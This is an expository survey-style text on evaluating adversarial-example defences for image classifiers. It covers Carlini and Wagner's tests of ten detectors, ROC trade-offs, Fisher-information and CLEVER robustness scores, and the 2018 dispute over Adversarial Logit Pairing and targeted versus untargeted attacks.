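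If a detector works only while the attacker doesn't know its weights or alarm threshold, a good test result depends on how well the defender can hide them.

### Kerckhoffs' principle and acceptable secrets

Cryptographers who follow Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883, publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret. Carlini and colleagues do not think it reasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, even if the attacker can only send queries. They accept a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it through queries.

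An encryption key meets both conditions. A fixed alarm threshold fails the second, because an attacker who can see which inputs the system rejects can gradually alter an image until it no longer triggers the alarm. Fresh random noise meets both, as long as the evaluation assumes the attacker knows its distribution.

The weights of a trained detector are a harder case, because the defender can replace them by retraining and an attacker may not be able to recover them through queries. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) measured how much protection secret weights give. They used a detector by Grosse and colleagues, who retrain the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in half and trained one protected network on each half. The attacker had full access to one network and used it to make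 adversarial examples for the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with an average $\ell_2$ change of 5.3, compared with 98% and 5.1 for unprotected networks. The attacker did not need the secret weights, because a network trained in the same way had nearly the same weaknesses.

### The ten detection methods

Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, taken from the first seven papers to offer such methods. They considered three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows both the classifier and the detector completely and must fool both at once. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the method but not the trained weights, as in the experiment with the split training set. For the attacks, they used versions of their own $\ell_2$ search, aimed at a chosen wrong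 class.

The table gives their main results for attackers who ignored the detector and those who targeted it. The distances are average $\ell_2$ changes. They were 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10 for an unprotected network.

| Detector | What it examines | Attacker ignores it | Attacker targets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues (extra class) | The image | MNIST: detects 98.5%. CIFAR-10: 70%, with 40% false alarms | MNIST distance 2.26 |
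| Gong and colleagues | The image, with a second network | MNIST: 98% accuracy. CIFAR-10: 70%, with 40% false alarms | MNIST distance 2.31 |
| Metzen and colleagues | Inner layers, with a second network | CIFAR-10: 81%, with 28% false alarms | CIFAR-10 distance 0.227 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | Minor principal components of the image | Works on MNIST only | Fails if the attack leaves those components alone |
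| Bhagoji and colleagues | A compressed version of the image | Not tested separately | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Li and Li (components) | Principal components of inner layers | MNIST: 62%, with 37% false alarms in the first stage | Had already failed |
| Grosse and colleagues (statistical test) | Whole sets of images | Misses sets of 100 MNIST and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Had already failed |
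| Feinman and colleagues (density) | Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | Works on MNIST only | MNIST distance 3.81 |
| Feinman and colleagues (dropout) | Agreement among randomised copies of the network | MNIST: 75%. CIFAR-10: 95% | MNIST distance 3.68, CIFAR-10 about 1.1 |
| Li and Li (blur) | A blurred version of the image | Corrects 80% of weak attacks | No increase in distance |

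Six of the ten methods performed much worse than researchers had believed even when the attacker did not try to evade them. Against the perfect-knowledge attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two were effective only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could evade every detector with changes too small for a person to notice.

To fool a classifier and a detector together, Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single function and attacked that. For Gong and colleagues' detector, they treated the alarm as one more class with the score

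$$(z_D+1)\cdot\max_j z_j ,$$

where $z_j$ are the classifier's logits and $z_D$ is the detector's output, which is positive for an alarm. Suppose that the highest logit is 8 for "cat" and $z_D$ is 0.5. The alarm class has a score of 12, so the system rejects the image. If the attacker then finds a change that gives "dog" a logit of 9, "cat" 7 and $z_D=-0.2$, the alarm class has a score of only 7.2. The combined function returns "dog", so the image has fooled the classifier and passed the detector. The search for such an image is the same kind of search as before, and it succeeded every time.

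Choosing the function to attack was sometimes difficult. Dropout detection runs an image through the network many times, switching off random parts each time, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. When Carlini and Wagner combined this variation with the logits in the same way as before, the detector still caught 60% of their adversarial examples. They then looked instead for images that many randomised copies of the network would all assign to the same wrong class, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. An evaluator who had tried only the combined function would have greatly overestimated the detector. Dropout detection still held up best, since attackers had to change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much to evade it. It is also the method that satisfies both of the conditions above, because its secret is fresh randomness.

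Several detectors had looked good because their designers tested them on weak attacks. Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of adversarial examples from FGSM and from an older attack that changes few pixels. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and falsely rejected 28% of clean images. Li and Li's component detector had caught 80% of examples from the L-BFGS search with no false alarms in its first stage. A detector trained on one attack can still work against another, and detectors trained on untargeted examples from MNIST also caught targeted ones. But none of the attacks that produced these training examples was designed to evade a detector.

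Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector relied on their finding that adversarial digits differ from clean ones in their minor principal components, the directions in which the images vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to border pixels. On MNIST, the minor components consist mostly of these pixels, which are nearly always black in clean images, and the attacks made them slightly brighter. An attacker can avoid this by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, where borders vary as much as the rest of the picture, there was no detectable difference.

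Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, later gave a more general reason for caution. Suppose that a detector and classifier together withstand all changes up to $\epsilon$, so that any such change to a clean image leads either to the right class or to an alarm. One can then use them to build a classifier that needs no alarm and withstands changes up to $\epsilon/2$. Given an altered image, the new classifier searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ for an input that the detector accepts, and returns that input's class. The search always succeeds if the detector accepts the clean original, which lies within that distance. Any input it finds is at most $\epsilon$ from the original, so its class must be correct. The search is far too slow for practical use, but the argument can be used to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible.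 Tramèr applied the argument to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

Carlini and Wagner included the zero-knowledge attacker only to show that some detectors fail even against a very weak opponent. Other researchers then cited the paper to justify testing only against that attacker. In later guidelines, Carlini and colleagues report that he and Wagner regret not making their purpose explicit.

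### The ROC curve and the cost of false alarms

A detector usually computes a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more adversarial examples but flags more clean inputs. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate (the share of adversarial examples that raise an alarm) against the false positive rate (the share of clean inputs that do) for every threshold.

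Suppose four clean images have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5, and four adversarial ones have scores of 4, 6, 7 and 8. With a threshold of 5.5, the detector catches three of the four adversarial images and rejects no clean ones. With a threshold of 3.5, it catches all four but also rejects one clean image. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises the detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image has a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. That is true of 15 of the 16 pairs here, so the AUC is 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

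False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, 100,000 inputs will include 100 adversarial examples. A detector with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 40% will catch 70 of them but also reject 39,960 clean inputs, so only about one alarm in 570 is genuine. With the same true positive rate and a false positive rate of 1%, it would reject 999 clean inputs, and about one alarm in 15 would be genuine.

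Rejecting 40% of clean images at random would cut the clean accuracy of Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 classifier from 91.5% to about 55%. Carlini and Wagner therefore advise researchers to report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve. A single accuracy figure is not enough, because a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never rejects clean images, or worthless if it rejects most images, clean or adversarial. Carlini and colleagues add that in some applications the system may reject adversarial inputs but must still classify ordinary noisy ones.

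### The Fisher information of the input

The failures of trained detectors made it attractive to compute a score from the classifier alone. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) proposed such a score in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*. It is based on Fisher information, which measures how strongly a probability distribution depends on its parameters. Statisticians normally apply it to the parameters of a model. Zhao and colleagues instead treated the input as the parameter, because a trained network's weights are fixed and only the input can change during an attack.

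A classifier turns an input $x$ into probabilities $p_1(x),\dots,p_K(x)$ for its $K$ classes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far these probabilities move when the input changes by $\delta$:

$$D(\delta)=\sum_k p_k(x)\,\ln\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x+\delta)} .$$

It is zero if the probabilities stay the same and positive otherwise. For a small change, one can expand $\ln p_k(x+\delta)$ up to the terms of second order. The first-order terms add up to $-\delta^\top\sum_k\nabla p_k(x)$. This is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, so any rise in one must come from a fall in others. The same fact removes part of the second-order terms, and what remains is

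$$D(\delta)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta,\qquad F(x)=\sum_k p_k(x)\,g_k g_k^\top,\qquad g_k=\nabla_x\ln p_k(x).$$

$F(x)$ is the Fisher information matrix of the input, with one row and one column for each input value. The formula weights each class by the probability the network assigns to it, so computing $F(x)$ doesn't require the true label.

For changes of Euclidean length $\epsilon$, this approximate divergence is largest along the eigenvector of $F(x)$ with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, where it equals $\tfrac12\epsilon^2\lambda_{\max}$. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is large, some small change to the input alters the probabilities a great deal; if it is near zero, no very small change does.

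For a CIFAR-10 image, $F(x)$ has 3,072 rows and columns, or more than nine million entries. Zhao and colleagues find its main eigenvector without writing out the whole matrix. They start from a random direction $v$ and repeatedly replace it with $\sum_k p_k(g_k^\top v)g_k$, rescaled to length 1, so that $v$ converges to the eigenvector. With ten classes, the matrix has at most nine eigenvalues above zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, use this limit to obtain the largest eigenvalue from a matrix with one row and column per class. On full-size ImageNet photographs, Zhao and colleagues' iteration took about 48 seconds per image, or about 3 seconds when they estimated the sum over classes from a random sample.

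A model with two inputs and two classes makes the calculation easy to follow. The score is $s=2x_1+x_2+b$, and the probability of class 1 is $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$. With the weights written as $w=(2,1)$, the two gradients are $g_1=(1-p)w$ and $g_2=-p\,w$, and the matrix simplifies to

$$F(x)=p(1-p)\,ww^\top,\qquad \lambda_{\max}=p(1-p)\,\|w\|_2^2 .$$

At a point where $p=0.9$, the eigenvalue is $0.9\times0.1\times5=0.45$. The score there is $\ln 9\approx2.20$, and the model changes its answer where the score is zero, so the distance to the boundary is $2.20/\sqrt5\approx0.98$.

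The divergence formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate as the change grows. For a move from this point to the boundary, it gives a divergence of about 0.22, while the true value is 0.37.

### Varying the input or the weights

Zhao and colleagues first used the main eigenvector as an attack, moving each image along it in a single step. Moving forwards or backwards along the eigenvector gives the same approximate divergence, so the attack uses the label to pick whichever way increases the loss. The score does not need the label, because the eigenvalue is the same both ways. On average, the smallest change that fooled a network had an $\ell_2$ length of 1.80 on MNIST, compared with 2.11 for a single step along the gradient. The advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-10 (1.06 against 1.11) and on ImageNet (0.47 against 0.48).

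They also tested whether the eigenvalue predicts how easily an attack succeeds. For 800 random images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the smallest successful change fell roughly linearly as the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue rose. This supports using the eigenvalue to compare images within one network.

However, Zhao and colleagues used information from outside the network to detect adversarial examples. They trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to separate adversarial images from clean and noisy ones by their 20 largest eigenvalues. Depending on the attack, the AUC was between 0.93 and 0.99 on MNIST and between 0.80 and 0.99 on CIFAR-10. When they trained the detector on one MNIST attack and tested it on another, the AUC was between 0.89 and 0.99, so the eigenvalues seem to capture something that these attacks have in common. It may be that the attacks stop soon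 after crossing a boundary, where the probabilities are still close together and $p(1-p)$ is large. An attacker who continued until the network gave the wrong class a very high probability could lower the eigenvalue again. None of the attacks tested was designed to evade the detector, so the results cover only zero-knowledge attackers.

Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, used the same kind of matrix but took its derivatives with respect to the weights:

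$$F_\theta(x)=\sum_k p_k\,\big(\nabla_\theta\ln p_k\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\ln p_k\big)^\top .$$

They describe this as a measure of how well an input fits what the network has learned. Even a small network can have a million weights, which would give the matrix $10^{12}$ entries, so they computed single numbers from it. One was the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Another measured the effect of moving the weights in the direction that a training step on the input would take, using the predicted class as the label.

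Their detector needs no second network and no attack samples, apart from whatever data the operator uses to choose a threshold. Martin and Elster tested it with a ten-step version of FGSM that carries momentum from one step to the next:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | AUC using the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5% | 52.5% | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.2% | 0.79 |
| Fruits-360 (116 kinds of fruit and vegetables) | 98.7% | 12.8% | 0.86 |

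Their AUC counts every altered image as adversarial, including those that failed to fool the network, which makes the task harder. Even so, the CIFAR-10 result is weak. If the scores of clean and adversarial images followed normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.79 would mean catching about 12% of adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 1%, and an AUC of 0.94 would mean catching about 45%.

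Zhao and colleagues' detectors had higher AUCs in most cases, but the comparison doesn't show that varying the input works better. The two groups used different networks and attacks, and only Zhao and colleagues trained on adversarial examples.

The two matrices measure different things, as the two-class model shows. With respect to the weights and the bias, the trace is $p(1-p)(x_1^2+x_2^2+1)$. Let the bias be zero and compare the points $(1,\,0.20)$ and $(0,\,2.20)$. Both have a probability of 0.9, both are 0.98 from the boundary, and for both the eigenvalue of the input matrix is 0.45. The trace of the weight matrix is 0.18 at the first point and 0.52 at the second, only because the second is further from the origin. A score based on the weight matrix may help to flag unusual inputs, but it does not estimate how large a change to the input would alter the answer, so it does not meet the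 requirement to vary the input.

### A score that meets the requirements and still misleads

The largest eigenvalue of the input matrix appears to satisfy all four requirements. Computing it requires no label, second model or attack sample. It measures the effect of varying the input. Computing it does not change the network, so clean accuracy stays the same unless the system then rejects inputs with high scores. It also covers shifts of probability towards any class, as untargeted attacks do.

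Now multiply the weights and the bias of the two-class model by 10. The new score is $20x_1+10x_2+10b$, which is positive for exactly the same inputs as before. The model gives the same answer everywhere, and the point is still 0.98 from the boundary. But its score is now 21.97, so the probability of class 1 differs from 1 by only about $2.9\times10^{-10}$. The squared length of the weights has risen from 5 to 500, and the eigenvalue is

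$$500\times2.9\times10^{-10}\approx0.00000014 .$$

| | Original model | Weights and bias × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for every input | Same | Same |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Probability of class 1 | 0.9 | 0.9999999997 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.45 | 0.00000014 |

The second model is about three million times less sensitive as measured by the eigenvalue, but the same change fools both models. The eigenvalue describes the probabilities very close to the point, where the second model's are almost flat. They fall steeply only near the boundary. The approximation predicts a divergence of $7\times10^{-8}$ for a move to the boundary, about ten million times smaller than the true value of 0.69.

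Defensive distillation did much the same to real networks by making their logits far larger. A distilled network would therefore tend to look very robust when measured by the eigenvalue, for the same reason the early attacks failed against it.

Zhang and colleagues propose comparing network designs by the largest eigenvalue, averaged over a dataset. When a network assigns one class a probability close to 1, this eigenvalue is small, which they take as a sign of "a stable and robust region". The two-class model shows that such a region need not be stable or robust. They report a strong correlation between their measure and vulnerability to attack, which could occur if the networks they compared assign similar probabilities to their answers. They present the measure as a complement to attacks, not a replacement.

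The eigenvalue can also mislead because it measures any change in the probabilities, including changes that leave the predicted class the same. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, call a change that raises the loss without altering the predicted class a "pseudo-attack". They generate training examples along the main eigenvector to avoid such changes. In the two-class model, however, a step of 0.5 along that eigenvector towards the boundary only lowers the probability from 0.9 to about 0.75, and a step the other way raises it, so neither step changes the predicted class.

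### The CLEVER score

CLEVER avoids the scaling problem by estimating a distance. Weng and colleagues started from a theorem about how fast the network's output can change. Let $c$ be the predicted class, and for another class $j$ let $m_j(x)=z_c(x)-z_j(x)$ be the margin between their logits. If $L_j$ is the largest size of the gradient of $m_j$ anywhere in a ball of radius $R$ around the input, then no change smaller than

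$$\min\Big(\min_{j\neq c}\frac{m_j(x)}{L_j},\;R\Big)$$

can alter the predicted class. For $\ell_2$ changes, the size of the gradient is its Euclidean length. A car with 100 km to go and a top speed of 50 km/h needs at least two hours, and the theorem uses the same reasoning, with the margin as the distance and $L_j$ as the top speed.

In the two-class model, the margin is 2.20 and the gradient has length $\sqrt5$ everywhere, so the bound is $2.20/\sqrt5$, or about 0.98. Multiplying the weights and the bias by 10 multiplies both the margin and the gradient length by 10, so the bound doesn't change.

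For a real network, finding $L_j$ exactly is too hard, so CLEVER estimates it. It picks 1,024 random points in the ball, computes the gradient at each and records the largest gradient norm, then repeats this 500 times. Extreme value theory limits the shapes the distribution of such maxima can take. Weng and colleagues fit a distribution with a finite upper end to the 500 maxima and use that upper end as the estimate of $L_j$. The untargeted score is the smallest result over all wrong classes.

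CLEVER uses no label or attack samples and does not change the network, but it is slow. *Attack as Defense* reports that one untargeted score for a CIFAR-10 image takes about 1,150 seconds on a single graphics processor. It also reports average scores of 0.385 for 100 clean CIFAR-10 images, 0.274 for FGSM examples and 0.0005 for examples from the Carlini and Wagner attack. That attack searches for the smallest successful change, so its images end up just past the boundary. A detector that relied on low scores would catch those images easily, but many FGSM examples would be hard to tell from clean ones.

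A valid lower bound cannot exceed the distance to a known adversarial example. Weng and colleagues checked this on three ImageNet networks. For two of them, the $\ell_2$ score was too high on at most 4% of images. For the third, Inception-v3, it was too high on 15% to 25%, depending on the target class, though they describe the excess as fairly small. Their averages for smaller networks show larger errors. For a simple CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score for the easiest wrong class was 0.599, but the Carlini and Wagner attack reached that class with an average change of 0.262.

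Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample places a staircase function in front of an undefended network. The function rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels per unit, about the precision of a normal image file, so the network works as well as before. The staircase is flat except at its jumps, and a random point almost never lands on one, so CLEVER would compute a gradient of zero at every sample and return the highest possible score, $R$. Weng and colleagues set $R$ to 5, ten times the $\ell_2$ budget that RobustBench uses on CIFAR-10.

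The theorem behind CLEVER does not cover functions with jumps. Goodfellow noted that replacing each jump with a steep, narrow ramp satisfies the theorem's conditions. However, CLEVER's samples will still miss the ramps if they are narrow enough. Rounding in computer arithmetic can have a similar effect by turning very small gradients into zeros. Both are cases of gradient masking, which also makes attacks fail.

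Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that they designed the score for developers with full knowledge of the network. It uses logits, so it avoids the vanishing gradients of the softmax. A developer who knows the system contains a staircase can run the input through it as usual but ignore it when computing gradients, because its output is nearly equal to its input. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network and 100 images, and found that preprocessing no longer raised the score. For the easiest wrong class, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 when the system first reduced the colours to 3 bits per channel, and 0.115 when it first compressed the image as a JPEG.

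This answers the staircase example if the developer knows which part of the system hides the gradient. Goodfellow had already acknowledged that a user who knows the cause may be able to get reasonable estimates. His remaining objection was that CLEVER gives no warning when gradients vanish for a reason nobody has noticed, so a user who gets a high score cannot tell a robust network from a failed estimate.

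## 2018: targeted and untargeted attacks in the dispute over Adversarial Logit Pairing

Like the untargeted CLEVER score, the distance from an image to its nearest error is a minimum over all the wrong classes. If $d_t(x)$ is the size of the smallest change that makes a network assign the image $x$ to class $t$, and $y$ is the true class, that distance is

$$d(x)=\min_{t\neq y} d_t(x).$$

Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one. If an attacker makes a network label a cat "truck", the answer is wrong whichever label the attacker wanted. The reverse does not hold, because an attacker who wanted "truck" and got "dog" has caused an error but missed the target. In 2018, this difference became part of a dispute over a defence called Adversarial Logit Pairing.

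### What each kind of result proves

A successful targeted attack demonstrates more than a successful untargeted one. Carlini and Wagner called untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" and left them out of their 2016 study of attacks. A defense, however, demonstrates more by resisting untargeted attacks, because this means that an attacker cannot cause any misclassification, whereas resisting a targeted attack rules out only the class that the tester tried.

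Suppose an attacker can push 60 of 100 correctly classified images into some wrong class within the budget. A tester draws one wrong class at random for each image, and only 5 of the images can be pushed into the class drawn. The model's robust accuracy against untargeted attacks is 40%, but it scores 95% if the tester counts every image that can't be pushed into its randomly drawn class as robust.

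A gap this wide requires many classes. With ten classes, a random target has at least a one in nine chance of being a class that a vulnerable image can reach, so 60 vulnerable images would give at least about 7 targeted successes on average. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the same 60 images would give about 5 successes on average if each could reach about 83 of the 999 wrong classes. If each could reach only one, the tester would expect 0.06 successes and would probably report a score of 100%.

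Measured distances show the same pattern. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) searched for the smallest successful $\ell_2$ change to each image. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially, the median was 0.72 for untargeted attacks and 1.16 for targeted ones, or about 1.6 times as large. On an undefended ImageNet network, the medians were 0.13 and 0.40, so the targeted median was about three times as large. This comparison is rough because the two networks differ in more than the number of classes.

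Testers also report the results of targeted attacks in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of images that the network assigns to the target class. Accuracy under targeted attack is the share that it still classifies correctly. The two need not add up to 100%, because the network can assign an image to a wrong class other than the target.

A low success rate may only mean that the attack searched poorly. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 undefended ImageNet networks, using randomly chosen target classes. One-step FGSM produced the target class on fewer than 3% of images at every setting, and allowing larger perturbations lowered its success rate. The iterative version, run for ten steps, had a high success rate on all 18 networks.

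### How Adversarial Logit Pairing works

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) set out to make adversarial training work on ImageNet, where earlier defences had error rates of about 99% under strong white-box attacks.

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network that a photograph of a cat and its adversarial version both belong to the class "cat". It gives no sign that they are two versions of the same photograph. Adversarial Logit Pairing (ALP) adds a penalty for differences between their logits. For a batch of $m$ images $x_i$ with adversarial versions $\tilde{x}_i$, training minimises

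$$J(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|z(x_i)-z(\tilde{x}_i)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $J$ is the training loss without pairing, $z$ gives the logits, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose that the logits for "cat", "dog" and "truck" are (8, 2, 1) on the clean image and (5, 4, 1) on the adversarial one. The network answers "cat" both times, but the penalty is $3^2+2^2+0^2=13$. To reduce it, training has to bring the two sets of logits closer together.

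A network can also reduce the penalty by making all its logits smaller. Dividing the example's logits by 10 lowers the penalty to 0.13 without changing either answer. Kannan and colleagues suspected a similar effect in clean logit pairing, a variant that takes less computation and penalises differences between the logits of randomly paired clean images, usually of different classes. It worked surprisingly well on small datasets, so they also tried penalising large logits directly, which they called logit squeezing. Neither variant needs adversarial examples during training.

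On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues reported that ALP reached 27.9% white-box accuracy at a budget of 16/255. Adversarial training without the pairing penalty reached 3.9%, and the best earlier defence reached 1.5%. Clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 78% for an undefended network of the same design.

The 27.9% was the lowest accuracy under any of eight attacks, but all eight were targeted, either at a random class or at the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. They also used at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each. Ten such steps cover at most 20/255, so an attack that uses the full budget of 16/255 has little left for changing direction.

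### The re-evaluation by Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released with their code. They used the original paper's threat model: full access to the network, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255 and targeted attacks.

They began with the released evaluation code, which ran projected gradient descent for 20 steps by default. Raising this to 100 steps lowered the network's accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own version of the attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until it converged. With random targets, the attack made the network predict the target class on 98.6% of images, and the network classified only 0.6% correctly. Untargeted attacks reduced its accuracy to 0.1%.

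Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that the surface was sometimes bumpier for the ALP network than for an ordinary network, and lower close to the image. Attacks on the ALP network took more steps to converge but eventually succeeded, because the defence had masked the gradients without removing the adversarial examples. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, both networks had an accuracy of roughly zero.

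The number of steps mattered far more here than the choice between targeted and untargeted attacks. With more steps, even the targeted attacks that Kannan and colleagues had chosen reduced accuracy almost to zero, and switching to untargeted attacks lowered it by only another half a percentage point.

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that the figures in their paper came from other, unreleased models. The re-evaluation therefore refutes the robustness of the released network but not the 27.9% figure. However, that figure came from attacks of at most ten steps, and even 20 steps had been too few on the released network.

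Engstrom and colleagues also criticised the use of targeted attacks during training. ALP's inner search lowers the loss on one chosen wrong class, rather than raising the loss on the true class as Mądry and colleagues' does, so the network may never train against the easiest errors. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) supported this objection with experiments in which training on untargeted examples led to higher robust accuracy.

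Brendel and colleagues later tested an ALP network for ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, and found that untargeted attacks needed much smaller changes than targeted ones. The median smallest $\ell_2$ change needed for a successful attack was 0.51 for targeted attacks and 0.09 for untargeted ones. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, targeted attacks with a budget of 0.04, or about 10/255, reduced accuracy to between 0.6% and 1.5%, depending on the attack. Untargeted attacks reduced it to 42.5% with a budget of 0.0015, which is less than half of one step on the 0-to-255 scale and too small for an ordinary image file to record.

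### Logit pairing on smaller datasets

Engstrom and colleagues examined a single network, trained with the pairing penalty but without the usual training on adversarial examples. Mosbach and colleagues tested the whole family of logit pairing methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They tried many combinations of step size and number of steps, then repeated the attack from many random starting points and counted an image as a failure if any run succeeded. On MNIST, the default attack used 40 steps of 2.55/255 from one starting point, while the strongest used 200 steps of 50/255 from each of 10,000 starting points.

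| Dataset and attack | Training method | Accuracy, default attack | Accuracy, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| | Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| | Adversarial training on half of each batch | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| | The same with ALP | 97.2% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| | Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% |
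| | Adversarial training on half of each batch | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| | The same with ALP | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, targeted | Released ALP network | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| | Adversarial training only | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| | The same with ALP | 25.4% | 16.5% |

The two variants that required less computation gave almost no robustness. On Tiny ImageNet, the released ALP network scored higher than plain adversarial training under the default attack but far lower under the strongest one.

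Adding ALP to adversarial training may improve robustness a little. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points, or two of the 1,000 test images, while clean accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The gains on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were larger, but on both datasets ALP slightly lowered robust accuracy when all the training images were adversarial. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the gains were real robustness or another effect of a distorted loss surface.

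### The case for targeted evaluation on ImageNet

To justify using targeted attacks, Kannan and colleagues cited *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which used untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but random target classes on ImageNet. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are similar, including a large number of dog breeds. If a small change turns a German shepherd into a Doberman, the error may not mean much, since people confuse similar breeds too. It still counts as a full success for an untargeted attack. A random target is usually unrelated to the original class, so reaching it shows that the attacker controls the output.

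Athalye and colleagues gave this advice for evaluating attacks, while attacking other people's defences. In the same passage, they added that a defender has the harder task of showing robustness to untargeted attacks. Engstrom and colleagues, who include Athalye, argued against ALP that the recommendation does not extend to training a defence or showing that one is secure.

The worked example shows why random targets do not solve the problem of similar classes. Suppose that 5 of the 83 wrong classes an attack can reach from a vulnerable image are near-synonyms of the true class. The other 78 are serious errors, but a target chosen at random from the 999 wrong classes is one of them only about 8% of the time. Random targeting therefore excludes the trivial errors but also misses most of the serious ones.

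A defence can also raise its score under random targets without protecting any image from untargeted attacks. If it reduced the number of classes an attacker could reach from each vulnerable image from 83 to 8, the expected number of targeted successes would fall from 5 to about 0.5, and the score would rise from 95% to 99.5%. An untargeted attacker could still fool the network on the same 60 images.

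Testers can deal with near-synonyms more directly by changing what counts as an error. They could, for example, treat all dog breeds as one class and run an untargeted attack against the merged classes. They could also measure top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest scores. Kannan and colleagues reported a top-5 accuracy of 55.4% for ALP, but again only under targeted attacks.

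### Judging a defence by the threat model it states

A robustness claim can be true without being strong enough to be useful. To refute a claim, an attacker must stay within the threat model that the defender stated. Athalye and colleagues followed this rule for every defence they examined, noting that imperceptible adversarial examples are often easy to find by breaking it. Carlini and colleagues apply this rule to the choice of norm too. If a paper claims robustness to $\ell_2$ changes of up to 1.5, adversarial examples with an $\ell_\infty$ size below 0.1 do not break its defence.

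The rule covers the attacker's goal as well as the budget. Kannan and colleagues claimed robustness only to targeted attacks on ImageNet, so Engstrom and colleagues based their refutation on the 0.6% accuracy under targeted attack. They also reported the 0.1% accuracy under untargeted attack for completeness, but said it lay outside the claim. If only the untargeted accuracy had collapsed, the claim would have been correct, but the defense would not have helped a user who needed protection from any misclassification.

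A defender cannot use the rule to limit how hard the attacker searches. Carlini and colleagues point out that few reasonable threat models would allow an attacker 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. The ALP paper tested its defense with ten-step attacks, but its threat model did not limit attackers to ten steps.

### Searching for each wrong class separately

An untargeted attack is in principle easier than a targeted one, but an untargeted search can miss errors that a series of targeted searches would find. The usual untargeted search tries to increase the margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the true logit. The wrong class with the highest logit can change from point to point, and the search follows the gradient for whichever one is highest at the current point.

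Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, illustrate this with one input and three classes. To put numbers to their example, let the true class be 0 and let the input change by any $\delta$ between −1 and 1, with

$$z_1-z_0=-0.5+0.4\,\delta,\qquad z_2-z_0=-0.5-0.8\,\delta .$$

Class 1 can never win, because its difference is at most −0.1. Class 2 wins at $\delta=-1$, where its difference is 0.3. To the right of zero, class 1 has the larger difference, so an untargeted search that starts there moves right to $\delta=1$ and stops with the answer still correct. An untargeted search from a random point fails half the time, and two independent ones both fail a quarter of the time. A search targeted at class 2 moves left from any starting point and always succeeds.

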